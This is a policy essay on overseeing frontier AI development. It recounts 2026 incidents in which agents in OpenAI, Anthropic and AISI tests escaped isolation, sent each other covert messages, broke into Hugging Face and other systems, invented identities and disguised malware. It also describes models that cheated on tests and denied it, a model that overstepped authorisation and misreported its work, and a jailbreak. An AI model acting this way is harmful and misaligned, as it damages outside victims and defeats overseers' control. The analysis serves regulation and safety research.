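The best-documented incident before release involved a research model of this kind. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several models it didn't plan to release. Agents in many of these runs were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, one of them left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance.

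In early July heavy activity by the agents brought the server down. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, rebuilt the server and let testing resume. By 8 July, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, the agents were exchanging messages again. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

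About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Many already had the correct answers to their tasks but continued because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that the test also checked how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

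Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs events from a conference talk, OpenAI confirmed its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs during those ten weeks.

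OpenAI's internal tests lacked several protections that its customers have. OpenAI had switched off the software that blocks risky hacking requests to measure the most that the models could do. It was also reading the models' written reasoning to monitor many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it did not do so for these tests. When it later tested the models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI already knew what to look for.

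### Other incidents of 2026

In the days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), badly configured evaluations going back to April caused the incidents at Anthropic. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, one of which published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

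The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, also had an accident. It found that agents in a routine test of hacking ability had acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve it, and rewrote files to look harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

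In October, the British AI minister said an OpenAI agent had accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) describes similar activity on American government sites over the summer. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a block on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

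| Incident | Stage | When it happened | Known scale | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Training, then testing | 10–13 July, after warning signs from 12 May | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack | Hugging Face within a week, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | Testing | From May | About 18,000 messages | Months, and outside researchers found it |
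| Anthropic models breach outside organisations | Testing | From April | Three organisations, and 15 systems ran a malicious package | Up to about four months (30 July) |
| Meta models reach outside networks | Testing | By July | Apparently smaller than OpenAI's | Soon after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Mythos 5 acts against real targets in an AISI test | Testing by a government | By September | One test, which ran for about an hour | AISI disclosed it by September |
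| OpenAI agents on government websites | Unclear | 2026, including the summer | Sites in Australia and the United States | By late September for the American sites |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | Training | 20 September | One agent | Within five days |

None of the incidents in the table clearly came from employees using a model for their ordinary work. That may be because internal use is safer than testing, but companies also have less reason to disclose an accident that affects only themselves. Several of the cases became public because there was an outside victim or outsiders found the evidence.

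### Which rule would have prevented them?

A compute threshold aimed at frontier training runs would probably have covered the main model in the July breach, because OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Notifying a regulator of the run would not have prevented the breach. Refusing permission for the run would have, but it would also have stopped every other use of the model. A licence that required secure isolation would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed that it worked, and a regulator inspecting it in May would probably have agreed, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody had found. A licence that required monitoring of every test would have had a better chance of preventing the breach.

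Compute rules fit the other cases less well. Anthropic's breaches came from mistakes in setting up tests, which a regulator couldn't have seen when approving the training run. AISI didn't train the model it tested, so it wouldn't have needed a licence. A compute rule could have covered the September training run, but its effect would again have depended on conditions that applied during the run.

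A test before release is unlikely to have prevented any of the cases whose stage is known. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a requirement to test models before release wouldn't have applied to it. In September the model was still in training. At Anthropic, Meta and AISI, the agents did the harm during tests. Measuring how well a model can hack means removing its safeguards and telling it to attack something. A law that requires more of these tests before release therefore creates more chances for accidents, unless it also regulates how companies run the tests.

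Rules that apply during development would have offered more chances to intervene. A requirement to stop the affected work once agents defeated its controls would have given OpenAI reason to stop about six weeks before the breach and again on 5 July. At Anthropic, a second team could have checked that each test was isolated before it began, and reviewing the logs promptly might have caught the first breach before the others happened. AISI would have needed the same rules, even though it isn't a developer. Too little is public about the Meta and Australian cases to say what would have worked there.

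In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside service even though the company had tightened its controls over the summer. OpenAI stopped the run, and nobody has reported damage on the scale of July's. So development-stage oversight may often only be able to catch failures early, not prevent them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks catching failures afterwards isn't enough by itself. In an NCSC statement, he called for strong safeguards from the outset and real-time oversight.

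### Tests during training

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' policies typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions under which the companies would halt development. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute or a stage of development.

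According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an early version of OpenAI's framework required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* prefers this to Anthropic's longer testing interval at the time. It cites an earlier finding that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might plausibly appear over a threefold increase or less, and a developer that tested too rarely would miss it.

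Even a test at every doubling of training compute leaves a long gap at the end of a run. In the earlier example, a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 70 days. If the last test before the end comes at half that total, the developer trains for the final 35 days without testing. With a test at every fourfold increase, the gap could be more than 52 days. Tests therefore become less frequent as the model gets stronger. A calendar rule, such as a test every ten days, would space them evenly but require seven tests instead of perhaps four or five.

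The choice of test matters as much as the timing. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the July model, it found that as the run went on, agents had increasingly probed their environment for hidden files and ways to cheat, and had sent each other unauthorised messages more often. Tests of hacking ability would not have detected either trend. OpenAI could have measured both behaviours at every checkpoint and stopped the run when they became more frequent.

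OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and testing with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the work. This rule is much stricter than a periodic test and can catch dangers nobody predicted, but it depends on the models continuing to write down reasoning that reveals what they are doing.

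Government advice has moved in the same direction. On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they tell operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to assess the risks before a run starts. They also define a new kind of incident, in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and gets past its operator's controls, without having been tricked into it by an attacker. The system is then the source of the harm rather than the victim, as it would be in an ordinary cyberattack. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, also covers the practices that developers most urgently need while building models. The institute now holds that risks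 emerge during development, so testing a model just before release comes too late for some of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Somebody has to check that a company follows its own rules. In Amodei's September essay, Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI. Companies already work with outside testers, but mostly give them access to a model for a limited time.

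The investigation of the July breach shows how much this kind of access can leave out. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had six days with limited records. They didn't evaluate the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster because it fell outside the dates they were asked to examine. An embedded evaluator would not have had to ask for those records afterwards.

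The amount of material is also a problem. The three-person team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The team found the model unreliable for this but judged that they couldn't read everything by hand in the time available. They saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). An embedded team would have the same difficulty unless it was large, had more time, or could use another company's model.

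Even good access may not be enough. In late May, people inside OpenAI noticed the unauthorised messages, but nothing happened because the warning didn't reach the people who could stop the work. An outside evaluator working alongside them would have done no better without a way to directly contact the company's leadership or a regulator.

Access also creates risks, since every extra person who can reach the weights is another way they could leak. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches kinds of access with the risks they create, drawing on workshops and consultation with 39 experts. To answer most of the July questions, an evaluator would have needed the logs but not a copy of the weights, which suggests giving access to logs first.

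Evaluators also cannot rely on voluntary arrangements to last. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a country that hosts no major developer has little leverage if the companies or their home government change their minds. Britain also plans to amend its cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Evaluators could compare those reports with their own findings.

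### Safety cases for a training run

In September OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Earlier discussion was mostly about deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already allowed for safety cases in decisions about development and internal use. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for a case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

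A safety case for a training run only has to show that the run won't do unacceptable harm while it lasts, not that the finished model will be harmless. The developer could argue that the agents can't leave their environment, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff would stop them before they caused serious damage. Unlike a forecast of the finished model, each of these claims can be checked with drills, for example by staging a breach and timing the response.

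OpenAI's July breach would have been a hard test for such an argument. The claim about isolation was wrong, even though OpenAI had tested it. The second claim would have failed on inspection because nobody monitored the reasoning in those tests. The third was doubtful too, since security staff intervened on 5 July but let testing resume within days. A reviewer could have found the missing monitoring without knowing about the undiscovered flaws. That is a good reason to require safety cases, though it assumes that the reviewer looks at the tests as well as the training run.

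The steps of an argument can also fail together. Suppose isolation and monitoring each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, agents escape unnoticed in one run out of a hundred. But if agents that break out of isolation can usually also disable the monitor, they escape unnoticed in close to one run out of ten. In July agents obtained administrator rights on internal systems, so a reviewer should ask whether agents with such rights could reach the systems that run the monitoring.

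A safety case also becomes outdated during a training run because the model changes. A developer could write one for the start of training and be required to update it when a checkpoint test gives a surprising result or an incident disproves one of its claims. If a regulator approved the safety case once and never reviewed it again, it would be little more useful than an ordinary licence.

### When companies stop themselves

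OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the July breach and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning. On 18 August it announced that it had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). During the pause it moved staff to security and alignment work and ran smaller experiments to gather evidence that its controls worked. OpenAI says the work came at a significant cost and delayed its research.

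The agent that contacted an outside chatbot did so 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest run. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to the activity on American government sites, and reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Whichever account is right, OpenAI learned by resuming training that the August pause had not fixed the problem.

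Anthropic stopped less of its work. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Stopping only the dangerous kinds of training disrupts less work than stopping everything, and makes more sense if the company knows which kinds are dangerous. At both companies, the people taking the risk decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume.

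Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safeguard commitments, included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, just as a national ban can. But most companies lack a significant lead most of the time, so the new condition would rarely require a pause.

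Anthropic's August pause shows that a company may still stop after an accident, when the danger is obvious and its competitors are under the same scrutiny. The old pledge was meant for a harder case, in which tests show that the safeguards are inadequate but nothing has gone wrong yet. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of what a company would do then. Regulators could require a pause, using the same condition for every company so that none fell behind its competitors by complying. A simple rule would make a developer stop the affected work after a serious control failure and let it restart once an outside evaluator had checked the repairs. The American agencies' October practices include part of this, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They recommend independent auditors and working shutdown mechanisms before agents restart, but leave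 the decision to resume with the company's senior leadership.

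## What can tests of a finished model show?

Testers can give a finished model tasks and observe what it does, rather than guess its abilities from the size of its training run. In 2026, test results led developers to restrict some models and cancel the release of another. That year, models also solved some of the hardest tests almost as soon as those tests were ready.

### From a threat to a decision

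A capability evaluation starts with a threat described precisely enough to test for. "Critical" is the highest threshold for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model crosses it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also crosses it if, when given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

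Testers can't have a model attack a real power company, so they build substitute tasks. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps across several machines.

The testers also choose which tools the model gets, such as a computer with hacking software, and how many tokens it can use. AISI caps its standard challenges at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and admits that this understates their abilities. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million, and the newest models were still improving when they reached that limit. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards as well.

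A test score alone rarely settles whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI's threshold contains no number, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many". For GPT-6 Astra, the company combined automated tests with assessments by human experts. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. While the evidence was incomplete, it expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

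Acting on "cannot rule out" is more cautious than waiting for proof. In the rule for forbidding a training run, it lowers m, the chance of missing a dangerous model, but raises f, the chance of blocking a safe one. For a Critical model, OpenAI then requires safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and after release.

### Thirty-two steps through a company's network

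AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

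Some weeks later, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones, attempts finished | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | Not completed |
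| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The doubled score by itself is therefore weak evidence of improvement, but the result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement much more likely.

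A modest gain in reliability can also produce a large jump on a long task. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had to complete every one. To finish 30% of its attempts, it would have to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, because 0.963^32 is about 0.3. To finish 60%, it would need about 98.4%. Its failure rate per step would only have to fall from 3.7% to 1.6%, and improvement at the step where it usually got stuck might account for most of the difference.

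In AISI's April test, the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. The lack of a penalty matters a lot because an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can retry freely has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In a real company, a failed first attempt may alert the security staff, and the attacker may not get a second.

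### What compute could not have shown

Anthropic claimed that Mythos was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited Mythos Preview to a group of partners who would use it for defence (also described in Jowers, 2026, *Mythos or mirage*, a blog post from Airbus's security business). A government could have learned from a compute threshold that the model was large, but not that the problem was hacking or that security teams would gain most from early access.

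Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one from April, and that the Glasswing partners received the April version. AISI's newer checkpoint was probably the April version too. If so, AISI's first published score was for a weaker model than the one already in use.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers with safeguards that refuse dangerous hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders later.

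Part of the evidence for the rating was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had got into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

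OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards worked, which is a separate question from what the model can do without them. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried five would get through about 36% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds software that screens requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These systems sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security work.

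OpenAI judged its own model and safeguards, and released Astra two days after announcing the rating. Outside support for the rating came later, on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. The models received only an objective, then ran experiments and built their own tools. That is close to OpenAI's description of a Critical attack, in which a model works from a broad goal to attack a protected target.

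On 28 September OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

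These tests measured how a model tends to behave, and neither a capability threshold nor a compute threshold would have caught the problem. A model can do better on capability tests while doing worse on behavioural ones. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. The same persistence may have made it more likely to carry on without permission.

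OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's account of its tests, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two things Jain had said GPT-6.1 lacked. GPT-6.2 may well have been much more honest in its reports than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI sets the standard and decides when a model meets it, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard dropped.

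OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biological and chemical abilities and for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model released with it, got the same ratings except in self-improvement, where it fell short of High. A regulator could use that difference to restrict the use of Astra, but not Sol, in AI research.

### How tests wear out

A test is useful for comparing models only while some of them fail it. On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, no model succeeded before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. AISI also uses its standard challenges to estimate a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months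 since late 2024.

The method then stopped producing useful results. Six of the challenges would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. The longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much further either model could go. When AISI lifted the token cap, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate a horizon.

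Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If horizons double every 4.7 months, as in the February trend, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the time a five-month project ends. To keep the range unsolved for a year after completion, its designers would have had to aim for tasks about 12 times as long as models could manage when work began. Even that might not have been enough, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both ahead of the trend.

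Some dangers take even longer to test. To find out whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, researchers need human volunteers, a laboratory and months of work. In February 2026, the month Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos, Hong and colleagues published a trial with 153 novices that used models from mid-2025. Such a trial measures human performance directly, which an automated test can't do, but its results come too late to help decide whether to release the model it studied. It is more useful for checking whether the quick automated tests predict human performance.

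### What a score leaves out

The Zero Energy results probably understate what the models can do. AISI calls them a floor, because a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could all have helped the models. But the results probably also overstate how easily the models would get into a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he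 also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. In April Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint later completed the range. Even if a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

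Three hundred runs would cost only about $50,000, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, and testers could do many at once. People would still have to check the results, because models may cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI examined for cheating had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, similarly points out that testers who check only whether an AI agent booked a flight can miss a serious mistake it made in the process. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in real use.

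The results of behaviour tests depend heavily on the situation, even when nobody cheats. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face breach, and left tempting security systems within reach. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. AISI ran its own simulation, in which an agent could attack software suppliers outside its task. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Both results could be right, but a regulator with only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra safer than Sol in this respect, while AISI's figures point the other way.

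### Do testers have the time and staff?

The American government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At an assumed $300,000 per specialist, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for about 33 people.

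In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre, which is some evidence that developers don't regard it as a threat.

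In the autumn, three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hoped that the move would bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Influence over release decisions would help a testing body a great deal, but outsiders can't judge the quality of unpublished tests. A bill to write the centre into law passed the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would make it harder for one administration to close or move the centre, but would not by itself add staff.

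AISI is better off but still struggles to keep up. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own agents acted against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened its internet controls and began monitoring tests in real time before resuming most work around 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. AISI's results for Astra on Zero Energy appeared 89 days after the release, and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after that model's release. These results can still help companies prepare, but they came too late to influence either release.

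Private testers could add capacity, though they depend on the developer's goodwill. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers usually grant inside access under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

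Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire, because a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed. Each report would list the conditions under which its findings hold and would lapse when those conditions change. For AISI's April result, the conditions might be the checkpoint tested, the 100-million-token budget and the absence of defenders. This approach would be more honest than giving a single verdict, but it would create more work for testers who are already behind.

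### Is measured capability a better guide to harm than compute?

In the earlier example, with three links of 0.8 each between compute and harm, compute accounted for about a quarter of the variation in risk. A test measures ability directly, so it replaces the links from compute to accuracy and from accuracy to ability with a single link between the score and the model's real ability. If the correlation between score and ability is 0.9, the score accounts for about half of the variation in risk (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 0.72² is about 0.52). With these illustrative numbers, the test is a better guide than compute as long as that correlation is above 0.64.

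A good test is probably a much better guide than compute to which models deserve the most attention, and it also shows a regulator which danger to guard against. But when every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the score can't distinguish between them, and compute might be the better guide.

The harm a model does also depends on more than its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, yet agents running on it took part in the July breach of Hugging Face. Real networks have weaknesses that test designers leave out, and hundreds of agents worked on that attack. A regulator who had looked only at Sol's failures on the range would have badly underestimated the damage it could help to do.

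A model's success in a test is much stronger evidence than its failure. Heim and Koessler would let developers relax precautions such as strong security if a model turned out to be harmless, but the value of this depends on which precautions they relax. A developer that loosens the refusals on an API because the model failed a series of tests can restore them the same day if the tests prove wrong. If it loosens the protection of the weights and somebody copies them, a better test can't undo the copying.

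## Can a released model be withdrawn?

A developer may learn only after release that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggested. How much access it can then withdraw depends on whether it released the model to a few vetted partners, through an API to anyone with an account, or as open weights.

| | Vetted partners, on the developer's servers | Public API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
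| Access | The developer can end it partner by partner | The developer can end it for everyone within hours | Nobody can end it |
| Safeguards | The developer can change them | The developer can change them | Users can remove them |
| Copies of the weights | None outside, barring theft | None outside, barring theft | Anyone may hold one |
| Knowledge users have gained | Stays with a few people | Stays with many people, though logs may show who they are | Stays, and the developer has no logs |
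| Software built on the model | Breaks for a few customers | Breaks for every customer without a substitute | Keeps working |

Vetting users provides very little protection on its own. Meta vetted the researchers who received LLaMA's weights in 2023, but the weights leaked, and rejecting later applicants would not have removed the leaked copies. Anthropic can cut off its partners' access to Mythos 5 because they only send requests to the model and do not have its weights.

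A developer cannot take back what people have learned from a model, however it was released. Someone who used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after losing the account, and a rival that collected answers for distillation keeps them. With logs, the developer can at least find out who asked for what. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it says hurts it with customers.

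### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

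Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. Reuters saw the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

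The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic answered that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also had eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, attempt the exploit demonstration, and all eight succeeded.

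Anthropic has an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The government has published no comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. He also said no other department had to review the order, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and considered both extraordinarily strong.

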